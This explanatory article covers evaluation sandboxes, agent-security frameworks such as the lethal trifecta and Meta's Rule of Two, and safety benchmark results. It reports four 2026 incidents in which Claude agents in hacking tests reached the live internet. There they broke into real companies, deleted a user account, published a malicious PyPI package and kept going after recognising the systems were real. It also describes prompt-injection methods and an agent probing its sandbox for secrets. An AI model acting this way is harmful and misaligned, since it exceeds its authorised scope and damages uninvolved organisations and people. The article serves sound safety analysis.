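# Harm from AI agents that hold no sensitive data, and how realistic their test environments should be

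## What is an evaluation sandbox, and what was it built to protect?

An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computing environment where testers let an AI system act while limiting its effects on everything outside. AI developers and government institutes use sandboxes to learn what a new model can do before the public gets it. Sandboxes matter most for agents, which are language models that work toward a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. An agent with a shell can delete a file or send a message itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person follows it.

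In the summer of 2026, two testers found that running AI agents in a sandbox stocked with invented companies and data can still put real people and organisations at risk. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes Claude models that broke into the systems of three real organisations during exercises with fictional targets. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes agents that tried to deceive real people. These incidents surprised people who run such tests for a living.

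### How a test run works

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines some useful terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. Each attempt at the task is a trial, and testers run many trials because the same model may pass once and fail the next time. Two layers of software surround the model. On its own, a model only produces text, so the agent harness carries the model's requests to the tools and returns the results, which allows the model to act. The evaluation harness runs the test as a whole by supplying the instructions, recording the steps and computing the score.

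A trial's transcript is the record of the trial, and its outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The transcript may not match the outcome. For example, an agent might say at the end of a trial that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The outcome is also what matters when assessing harm.

The sandbox is where a model's requests become actions. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, an August 2025 post, explains how this works in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework. Inspect and the model both run outside the sandbox. The model reads the task and requests an action, such as listing the files in a folder. Inspect runs that command inside the sandbox and returns the output to the model as text. The model then makes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the trial ends.

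Isolation covers only the work that passes through the sandbox. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual page for this part of Inspect, a web-search tool runs outside the sandbox and stays connected when the sandbox's network is cut off. An agent may therefore be able to send queries to the outside world even when a tester is right that the sandbox has no internet.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

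Many of the relevant tests concern hacking, because a model that can break into a computer is useful to attackers as well as defenders. The standard exercise is the capture-the-flag task, which testers borrowed from human competitions. Ghanem (2025) describes the set-up in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The player connects to a vulnerable server where the organisers have hidden a string of text, the flag, and has to exploit the vulnerability to read it. Scoring is simple because a program only has to compare the player's answer with the flag. Anthropic began its own cyber tests in February 2025 with Cybench, a collection of 40 such challenges.

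The agent gets a fictional scenario and an objective. In the exercises that Anthropic later reviewed, the instructions didn't prescribe a method or limit where the agent could look for the flag. Scoring is by string match, so the agent gets the same point however it found the flag, even if the designer never imagined that route.

Ghanem complained that these tasks are too simple to reveal much about real attacks. Players publish solutions to the public ones. The score is all or nothing, so AISI had to add checkpoints and read through logs to find out how far an agent had got. The typical challenge has a handful of Linux machines on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. It has few false trails and nobody watching for intruders. A company's network has Windows machines, security staff and firewalls between departments, and much of an attacker's work there is tedious exploration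 that competition organisers would leave out.

AISI therefore moved toward cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that are used for security exercises and resemble the systems an attacker would face. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also distinguishes single challenges from ranges, where an agent must move across several connected systems. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that isolated capture-the-flag tasks cannot show whether current systems could autonomously carry out a realistic attack. The goal in a range may still be to capture a flag. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes a prompt from AISI's tests that directs the agent to compromise three networks and retrieve the final flag.

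Developers ship their models with cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous security work, but they often switch these filters off for capability tests. AISI wants to know the most that a model can do, and a filter that stops an attack also hides whether the model could have completed it. In a September 2026 follow-up, Anthropic called running without these safeguards "standard for cybersecurity evaluations".

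With its classifiers switched off, a model usually still has safety training, which shapes its behaviour, though developers sometimes also test "helpful-only" versions that lack it. The Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents had safety training but no classifiers, and Anthropic observes that testing without classifiers is safe only if the test is properly contained. In public use, a filter and a monitoring team help protect people from harm by the model, but during a capability test the sandbox has to provide that protection.

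### Containers, virtual machines and network rules

Most sandboxes are either containers or virtual machines. A container packages a program with the files it needs and makes the program appear to have a computer to itself, but it shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, disks and devices. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and has its own kernel. A supervising program called the hypervisor runs it on the real hardware.

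Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that isolate AI-written code. When they queried the kernel version from inside the only ordinary container, they got the host's exact version, because a container shares the host's kernel. A program in the container can therefore trigger any kernel flaw that an ordinary program could trigger on the host. To reach the host from a virtual machine, an intruder has to get past the hypervisor.

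The label alone does not show how strong the isolation is, though. The two researchers also checked 14 kernel features, each belonging to a known family of escapes or privilege gains. Eleven were reachable in the container, and 7, 11 and 12 in the three lightweight virtual machines. The lowest count, 5, came from a different type of product, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host. These figures show how much exposure depends on the particular product and its settings, but they do not rank the products by safety, because a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable.

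AISI chose virtual machines on dedicated servers for its ranges, largely for realism, according to Ghanem. Containers made it hard to include operating systems other than Linux or to imitate a defended network. The more realistic option also happened to provide stronger isolation, though this is not true of the network.

Network rules determine where a program in the sandbox can send traffic, and any path to systems outside is called outbound access. The settings that Inspect generates for a container by default block all network access. If a tester supplies a custom configuration, it replaces those settings, and Docker, the container software, then allows outbound internet traffic unless the tester blocks it. AISI documents this and recommends an internal network where machines only need to talk to each other. A range with several machines needs a custom network almost by definition, so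 its author has to restore the block by hand.

AISI's sandboxing guidance of 2025 sorts all this into three axes of isolation, which AISI names tooling, host and network:

- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code.
- Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the machine that runs the sandbox, or compromising it.
- Network isolation controls the model's interaction with external systems, the internet among them.

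The scheme is useful because a sandbox can be strong on one axis and wide open on another. In AISI's own test of July 2026, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and none of the agents tried to break out of them. But the network axis was open by choice, and the agents could cause trouble through it without escaping, so asking whether they had escaped the sandbox would have missed the problem.

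### What the walls protect

The 2025 post describes the sandbox as a way to limit a model's access to external systems and data, so that testers could measure dangerous capabilities without exposing sensitive resources. AISI was mainly concerned at the time that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure, but it also anticipated models that might attack their sandboxes on purpose. In both cases the likely victim is the tester. The guidance also covered the outside world through its network axis, but it left the setting on each axis to case-by-case judgement, which depended on what people thought an agent with a network connection would do.

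Security engineers commonly divide what they protect into three properties. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means nobody alters data or systems without authority. Availability means systems keep working for the people who rely on them.

Sandboxes have features to protect all three. For integrity, Inspect blocks Docker sandboxes from writing to folders on the host by default. AISI explains that an agent with write access to even one folder could rewrite the configuration there and give later tests more privileges than the tester intended. For availability, testers cap a container's processor time and memory, and Inspect limits the size of outputs so that a runaway command does not crash the evaluation.

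An AISI experiment suggests that protecting confidentiality by leaving secrets out of a sandbox is harder than it sounds. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox with no external network access apart from internal relays to language models, and prompted it to find out all it could about its situation. It identified the institute from domain names in the network configuration and inferred an employee's full name from a username left in another setting. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a chronology of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to the same facts. They tested one agent on one platform and told it to snoop, so the results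 are little evidence of what agents do unprompted. But the experiment shows that careful people can wrongly believe a sandbox contains nothing secret.

Even if the claim is true, it covers only the confidentiality of what is in the sandbox, not integrity or availability. An agent that starts with no secrets can still alter a stranger's database or overload a stranger's server if it has a path there. It can also collect other people's secrets, which the tester never put within its reach. An inventory of the sandbox would not reveal these risks.

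People used to judge a test range's risk by what it contained. Anthropic's post of 30 July 2026 says that advanced agents without access to sensitive information are "a substantial threat on their own", even though a range that contains only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". AISI similarly admitted that it had judged internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as capabilities grew. The old assumption was reasonable for earlier agents, because a model that gets lost after a few commands will do little damage with an open internet connection. A far more capable model could do more, even if everything in the range is still fictional.

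Anthropic's sentence is based on three incidents, which took up six of the 141,006 runs that the company reviewed, and a fourth that it disclosed in September, as SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic regards the first three as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The incidents show that such harm can occur to organisations that had no part in the test, but they cannot establish how often it will.

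So a tester has to ask what the agent can reach, not only what the sandbox contains. For many tests, the right response is to cut every connection. In cyber testing, however, that makes the test less realistic. The field moved from capture-the-flag exercises to cyber ranges to get closer to real conditions, and AISI deliberately allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. The answer depends on how realistic a test must be for its results to be meaningful.

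## How can an agent do harm without access to sensitive data?

To do damage, an agent needs only a tool that can change something and access to the thing it changes. Much of the advice on agent security concerns stolen data because researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks that steal data by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file and the agent follows them. Much of the later argument started from the work of Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), he called data disclosure the most common form of the risk he had seen demonstrated.

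### Three readings of "without sensitive data"

People who describe an agent as having no sensitive data could mean any of three things:

- The agent starts with no sensitive data.
- The agent never obtains any during the run.
- The harm does not run through disclosure.

A tester can try to establish that an agent starts with no sensitive data by listing what is in the sandbox, but AISI's experiment with OpenClaw showed that such a list can easily miss something. Whether the agent obtains sensitive data later depends on what it can reach.

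An agent that starts with no sensitive data can still get it from someone else's machine. For example, a tester might put an agent in a container that has outbound access but holds only a fresh copy of Linux and a shell, and ask it to find a flag. While searching, the agent finds a stranger's server with a weakness and breaks in. The server holds customer records, so the agent now has the personal data of thousands of people.

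Whether the harm comes from disclosure depends on what the agent does next. If it posts the records on a public page, the harm comes from disclosure, even though the tester supplied no secrets. If it wipes the server without opening the records, the owner loses the customer database even though the agent never held any sensitive data. An assistant with full access to someone's mailbox does hold sensitive data, but if it deletes all the mail, the harm doesn't come from anyone reading it.

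### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known rule of thumb about agents and data comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which names three features that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The combination is dangerous because everything an agent takes in ends up in one sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from instructions that someone else wrote into a web page. An attacker can therefore email an assistant and ask it to forward the owner's password resets. If the assistant can read the mailbox and send mail, it may well comply.

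This theft requires all three features. It fails, for example, if the agent has no private data to steal or no way to send it out. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the problem, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's Duo chatbot. In one case, a GitHub tool for agents combined all three features by itself, because it could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

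The trifecta models data theft well, but it does not cover an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published on 31 October of that year, extends the idea. Meta credits both the trifecta and a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

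- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that persists, such as a file, a database entry or an account setting. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should approve what it does. The rule is meant to hold until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. That may take a while, since *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attacks that got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time.

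Willison (2025), in his series *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule on 2 November because the phrase "change state" covered harms that his trifecta had left out. He later added an objection to the same post. Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", but Willison argued that the pair of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state can do harm even without private systems or sensitive data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and can post replies might follow a comment that tells it to post abuse. He also recognized that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

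Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that [B] covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. He said an agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, but "not with any systems that matter" for its user's critical security outcomes. His examples were an agent in a tight sandbox and one isolated from production (the live systems an organisation depends on).

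Ayzenberg's answer makes the rule consistent. An agent that can wipe a database worth protecting has [B], so the rule already covers it. But someone has to decide which systems matter, and he decides from the point of view of the agent's user. That leaves out a stranger's web server, which matters a great deal to the stranger but not to the user's security.

Meta gives the example of a research assistant that has [A] and [C] but not [B]. It browses the web, fills out forms and sends many requests to arbitrary addresses. To keep [B] away from it, Meta runs the browser in a restrictive sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions and limits the private information it receives. These measures protect the user but do little to protect website owners, whose sites the assistant can all reach.

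An agent that can hack into systems may also start a session without [B] and acquire it halfway through, like the agent in the empty container. The rule doesn't account for this because it treats [B] as something a developer can settle when designing the session.

Meta changed the label in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk" after the exchange, but as of June 2026 it still claimed in the text that a prompt injection reaching an agent with only [A] and [C] would have "no meaningful impact". Its example was an agent "operating in a test environment for training". Whether the claim is true for that agent depends on whether the test environment has outbound access, which the example doesn't specify.

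Meta recommended the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles, and listed agent mistakes, spam and excessive privileges among the threats it doesn't address. The rule is about attackers who hijack an agent, but in Anthropic's first three incidents the agents were pursuing the objective they were given in the test. An agent that reads nothing hostile can still choose a harmful way to reach its goal, so [C] alone may be enough for an agent to do harm.

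### Rogue actions and the older idea of integrity

A few months earlier, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) had drawn a more general distinction between two main risks. One is sensitive data disclosure, where an agent reveals private information. The other is rogue actions, which the paper defines as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating" agent behaviour.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* defines a rogue action as an operation that does not match the user's intent, either by accident or because of malicious content. Prompt injection is a key cause, but an agent can also take a rogue action without an attacker if it misunderstands an ambiguous request, or misreads the buttons on a complicated website and buys something by accident.

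The two risks overlap, however. In Díaz and colleagues' example of a misunderstanding, the agent emails sensitive information to the wrong Mike. That is both a rogue action and a disclosure, because the first term describes what the agent did and the second describes the result. Google's later definition of a rogue action also leaves out an agent that does exactly what a malicious user wants. For judging a test environment, it is more useful to ask whether the damage came from what someone learned or from what the agent changed, sent, published or used up. The second kind of damage is harm through action.

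Computer scientists worked out a formal version of this point in the 1970s. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) was the work of Kenneth Biba at MITRE, a research organisation, under a contract with the US Air Force. The military already had models for keeping secrets, which gave every program and every file a security level and then imposed two rules:

- A program may read a file only if the file's level is at or below the program's own.
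- A program may modify a file only if the file's level is at or above the program's own.

The second rule is meant to stop information from flowing downward. If a program with top-secret clearance could write to an unclassified file, it could copy a secret into the file.

A program at the lowest level can read only the lowest-level files. But the secrecy rules let a program modify any file at or above its own level, so this one can modify every file in the system. Even if the rules are perfectly enforced, it can overwrite the most important file. A tester who withholds every secret from an agent, and does nothing else, has created roughly this situation.

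Biba's example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many people with no clearance have good reasons to read it, but the military's logistics would depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should therefore be able to read it and almost no one should be able to change it, but a single security level can't express both. Biba's solution was to give programs and files a second label, an integrity level. A file's integrity level reflects how much damage sabotaging it could cause. For integrity levels, the rule for writing is reversed, so a program may modify a file only if the file's level is at or below the program's own. The program with no clearance can still read the routes but can no longer change them.

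Biba also proposed a policy for programs that take in bad information, called the low-water mark policy. When a program reads a file less trustworthy than itself, its integrity level drops to the file's level and never goes back up. This would prevent many prompt injections from doing damage, because an agent that had read an untrusted web page could no longer change anything important.

Biba recognized that reading less trusted data can lower a program's integrity level until the program can no longer modify the files it needs, and that only a restart fixes this. Agents that browse the web would have the same problem, since they mostly read untrusted pages.

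Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes on Biba's report, explains why secrecy is easier to guarantee than integrity. A program has to read a secret before it can leak it, but it can introduce bad information without reading anything. You can therefore protect a secret from a program you don't trust by keeping the secret away from it. But if a program has permission to write to a database, you have to either trust it not to corrupt the data or take away the permission.

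Biba's model needs someone to label everything, which limits its use for agents on the internet. A company can assign integrity levels to its own files, but a tester has no labels for other people's servers and no authority to enforce them there. The tester can apply such a rule only at the edge of the sandbox.

### How the damage happens

The simplest harmful action is deleting data. The agent needs write permission and some reason to use it, which can be an honest mistake. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for unsafe behaviour in agents, gave models a task involving a script that would destroy files. The models could discover this only by opening the script. Most of the models ran it without checking, but the Claude models inspected it first. The damage from such a mistake depends largely on whether there are backups and whether the agent can reach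 those too.

Altering data can be worse than deleting it, because people keep relying on data they think is correct. Planners would notice if Biba's route database vanished, but if someone quietly changed a few entries, they might send a convoy down a closed road. *OpenAgentSafety* includes a scenario in which an agent tampers with survey results to meet its task's requirements, and the person reading the survey would have no reason to suspect anything.

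An agent can publish a false accusation against someone without any private information, using public facts or invented ones. The post does damage as soon as other people read or copy it, so taking it down may not undo the harm. The victim may have no connection to the operator, in which case nobody has asked for their consent or prepared for their complaint.

An agent can also disclose things it has never read by publishing them. In another test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, a fired employee asked for a private code repository to be made public, and several models agreed. The agent only has to change a setting and doesn't need to open any of the files. This complicates the distinction in the Purdue notes, because the harm comes from disclosure but is made possible by the agent's permission to change who has access.

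An agent can do harm by deceiving a person into carrying out the harmful step. It needs a way to send messages and a plausible story, and it may benefit from people's trust in the account it is using. In Meta's example, a hijacked email assistant sends phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to its owner's friends, who have good reason to trust the sender. An agent can also use a fake identity to seem credible, as agents did with real people in AISI's July 2026 test. Removing all the secrets from an agent's environment does not prevent either kind of deception.

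Agents can also use up money, computing capacity and other people's time. An accidental purchase is a small example, but a customer-service agent that a fraudster talks into paying refunds could lose far more without revealing any personal information. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a demonstration agent for product returns. Google assumed that someone might manipulate the agent and put the safeguards outside the model, where they verify its actions and block dangerous requests. An action that is harmless once may also become harmful when an agent repeats it rapidly. For example, an agent that retries a failing request thousands of times could make a small website unavailable to everybody else.

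Attacks on third parties are the most serious of these harms for anyone who tests hacking skills. Díaz and colleagues say that the potential impact of a rogue action scales directly with the agent's authorised capabilities and tool access. This rule is sensible for an office assistant that can use only the tools it is given, but an agent that can exploit a weakness in someone else's system gains powers that nobody authorised. To estimate the possible damage, you need to know how capable the agent is as well as what it has permission to do.

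An agent can also leave behind material that people or other agents act on later. Biba called this an indirect threat and compared it to poison in food, which the victim eats voluntarily without the attacker ever touching them. His example in computing was a malicious routine that one program passes to another. Similarly, in one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download code. Some agents also keep a memory between tasks, and Díaz and colleagues warn that an injected instruction that gets into this memory can influence later, unrelated tasks.

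This kind of harm is difficult to trace. Biba observed that to block it, a system has to know at each access where the information originated and what path it took. The harm also outlasts the test. Shutting down the sandbox stops the agent, but a package it has published stays online until someone removes it, and machines that have already installed the package remain affected.

### How often did agents behave unsafely?

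*OpenAgentSafety*, which first appeared in July 2025, is useful because it gave agents real tools, whereas earlier safety tests often used imitation tools that returned canned answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, gave their agents a working shell, file system, browser and code interpreter inside a container. To avoid harming anybody, they ran local copies of websites, including a file-sharing service and a site for managing code. Other language models played colleagues and customers, who could message the agent and sometimes had bad intentions.

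The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, had GPT-4o generate variations and checked the results themselves, which gave them 356 tasks. They scored each run in two ways. A program checked the final state of the environment for a specific bad outcome, such as a missing file. A language model, GPT-4.1, read the agent's reasoning and actions to catch unsafe attempts that had failed.

Many agents got stuck before they reached the dangerous part of a task, often because they couldn't log in to a website or find their way around it. The researchers left these runs out when they calculated the unsafe rates:

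| Model | Unsafe according to the AI judge | Unsafe according to the final state | Got stuck before the dangerous part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 43% |

The headline range of 49% to 73% comes from the AI judge. It excludes runs that got stuck, so it is higher than the rate of unsafe behavior across all tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of the remaining runs, which is about 30% of all tasks.

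The two methods also rank the models differently. The AI judge rated GPT-5 and the two Claude models significantly safer than the other four. Judged by the final state of the environment, however, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 caused bad outcomes in about half of the runs that counted, compared with about a third for the other five models. This may be because more capable models complete more of what they start, including the unsafe parts, or because the judge was too lenient with them. The judge rated a run safe when the program had detected actual damage in about 15% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14% for GPT-5, compared with 6% to 9% for the others. The final state is the better measure of actual damage to users, such as missing files.

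The judge, GPT-4.1, was unreliable in general. Two people reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs and considered 72% of them unsafe, while the judge had flagged only 36%. It missed cases where the agent carried out an unsafe request without saying that it agreed to it. It also classified too many runs as stuck. The researchers therefore regard their unsafe rates as lower bounds.

Even when neither the user nor anyone else in the scenario had bad intentions, the models behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest rate, at 86%, but its rate fell to 30% when the user was openly malicious. It had apparently learned to refuse requests that sounded harmful, which helped little when the request sounded fine and the danger lay in how the agent carried it out. By contrast, o3-mini was unsafe in 81% of tasks with a malicious user.

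Unsafe rates also varied by tool. They were highest in tasks that involved browsing, at 59% to 75%, and the researchers suspect that long, cluttered web pages distract models from noticing danger. Tasks that involved messaging had unsafe rates of 45% to 70%. In one of them, the agents approved a large discount for a customer who wasn't entitled to any discount but asked persuasively.

These rates don't measure only harm through action, because the benchmark's eight categories mix action with disclosure. The highest range, 72% to 86%, was for "computer security compromise", and the researchers' example of that category is a leaked private key. Data loss and financial loss are closer to harm through action, but results there varied from model to model. "Spreading malicious content", which also consists mainly of action, had the lowest rates overall. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was unsafe in 28% of those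 tasks and o3-mini in 75%. Most models probably did better here because developers had spent years training them not to write abusive text.

All seven models are more than a year old, so the figures are best treated as historical. Newer agents get lost less often, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues expected, so they will reach the dangerous part of more tasks. The old rates don't show whether they behave better when they get there. The benchmark also has no category for an agent that attacks an organisation unconnected with its task. Its containers held only local copies of websites and simulated people, so there was no one outside the task for the agents to harm.

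## What happened when tests meant to be offline were connected to the internet?

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models taking hacking tests broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic reported three incidents, involving six runs, on 30 July. On 9 September, it added a fourth incident and revised its account of the first three. Its updated count was four incidents and seven runs. Four of the seven runs were repeats of a single test, and all four attacked the same company.

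### What the four tests had in common

All four incidents began as capture-the-flag tasks in environments built by the same outside partner, which Anthropic named in July as Irregular. Each agent was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither knew about the connection until July.

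The route to the internet varied across the four tests. In one, the agent's container could reach the internet directly. In two others, the agent got out through the machines it was supposed to attack. In the fourth, it found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access. A tester who checked only the agent's machine would have missed some of these routes. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every path to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs in real time during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

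Telling the agents they were offline probably made matters worse. When a website loads for an agent that has been told this, either the prompt is wrong or the website is part of the exercise. The second explanation is plausible because cyber ranges often contain realistic imitations of companies and services. Anthropic thinks the agents might have treated the real systems they found differently if they had been told about the internet connection.

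The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. A professional who tests a company's defences normally works from a written list of systems the client has authorised. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

In each run, one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In three of the four incidents, the agent went outside the test environment after it could no longer reach its intended target or had failed against it.

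### An agent that broke its own target

The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut the target off and made the task impossible. The agent recognised the problem and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's evaluation harness. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

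The agent first looked for other permitted ways to reach the target. When those failed, it explored its surroundings, found a route to the internet and came across a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. A password stored in a file gave it administrator access, which it used to collect more credentials and change settings to make the system easier to access. It also read the personal information of one person connected with the owner. The run ended because the agent had used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

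Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the agent kept trying to stop. Those attempts count in the model's favour, but they didn't reduce the harm to the machine's owner. A working abort command might have prevented the break-in even with the internet connection open.

### A target that shut down after 24 hours

The same route to the internet was still open months later, when an internal research model found it. Anthropic expects this model to be about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. The agent was working on its assigned target when the environment automatically shut the target down because it had reached the 24-hour limit in its settings.

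The agent went looking for the missing machine and ended up on the public internet. It ran several tests to see whether this internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. According to the July account, it then scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It suspected that a machine near its old target might hold the flag, and it assumed these nearby machines were targets set up for other competitors.

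The agent tried to break into several systems and succeeded with one, which belonged to a real company. The first version of the September account said that the agent had broken into several, but Anthropic corrected this a day later. The agent exploited basic, well-known weaknesses, such as exposed credentials. Once inside, it downloaded files and planted a script that allowed remote control.

More than 450 actions after the attacks began, the agent recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign, because the newest of the three models was the only one to stop on its own. But when researchers later replayed the transcript from the same point, the model usually carried on, so the stop may have been partly luck.

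### A real company with almost the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of a particular user. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the name. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. Irregular had given that company nearly the same name as a real one, whose web application was online.

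In its reasoning, the agent described the site as real, but it assumed it was allowed to attack the site because it could reach it from the exercise network and the name was right. It downloaded the email addresses of all the users (it counted 433), then read user data, found secrets, copied chat histories and deleted a user account. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

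The agent made the same mistake in three other runs of the test. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop in any of them. Anthropic said in July that these runs had the most serious impact of the incidents it had found.

Other agents had apparently got into the site before the one in the closely studied run. That agent found user accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. An account labelled as part of a capture-the-flag competition could mislead the next agent into thinking the site is part of the competition. The accounts also suggest that damage from repeated trials can build up when the target is real.

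### A malicious package on a public index

The incident with Claude Mythos 5 began with a task to hack another fictional company. The agent reached the real internet after about 30 actions. A document in the exercise mentioned a Python package that the company's staff would install, but nobody had published a package under that name on PyPI. The agent saw a chance to carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises victims through software they install themselves. Publishing a package may have been the intended solution, though Anthropic isn't sure, and it would have harmed no one in a sealed environment.

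Early in the run, the agent noted in its reasoning that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself again that the internet was simulated. It took more than 1,300 further actions to try to get the package published, most of them aimed at registering an account. When it needed a phone number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency to pay for one. These attempts failed, but the agent eventually found a way to register without a phone number.

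The agent published three versions of the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI's automated security systems removed it, less than an hour after it appeared. Anthropic first said the package was online for roughly an hour, then for about 90 minutes, and settled on the shorter figure in its correction of 10 September.

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malicious code. If so, none of them was an ordinary programmer's computer, and the damage was smaller than one might expect from 15 systems. But one vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials while installing the package, and the agent used them to get into that vendor's live database. The agent had no information about this vendor when it published the package. The run timed out while the agent was preparing another malicious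 package.

The vendor's scanner was itself a sandbox for running untrusted code. Its operator had set it up to confine harmful packages, but it held credentials that worked on a live system.

### What the agents changed and what they took

In all four environments, the agents started with only fictional data, but every agent obtained real secrets during the run.

| Model | Harm through action | Data obtained along the way |
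|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Changed a third party's system settings to make access easier | Credentials and one person's personal information |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and planted a remote-control script | Files from one company, along with access credentials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Deleted a user account and altered user records | Email addresses, chat histories and credentials |
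| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems | One security vendor's credentials and access to its database |

The two kinds of damage are hard to separate in practice, because credentials are data that also let an agent take further action. Mythos 5 got its first set of the vendor's credentials by publishing something, and used them to break in. The early version of Opus 4.6 needed a stored password to change any settings.

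The owners can also repair some kinds of damage but not others. If a company knows about a deleted account or a planted script, it can restore the account from a backup and remove the script. It can also replace stolen passwords, but it can't make copied chat histories private again. Some of that material is presumably in the test transcripts too, and Anthropic said in July that it could not release most of the transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations.

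These break-ins required little skill. According to Anthropic's July account, the agents in the first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. The agents' persistence seems to have mattered more. A person who had spent a day failing to find a flag, or who had to look for money to buy a phone number, would probably have asked the organisers whether something was wrong. The agents kept going, and only one of the seven runs ended because the agent recognised a real company and stopped.

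### How the incidents came to light

Nobody noticed any of this while it was happening. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and identified the first three incidents the next day.

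Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) linked the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and said they raised new questions about how AI developers secure their test environments. The incidents had different causes, though, because OpenAI's models had to get past the isolation, while the Claude models used connections that someone had left open.

The first review covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that the missing set contained the January incident. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* gives the same sequence. The break-in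 had therefore gone undetected for about seven months.

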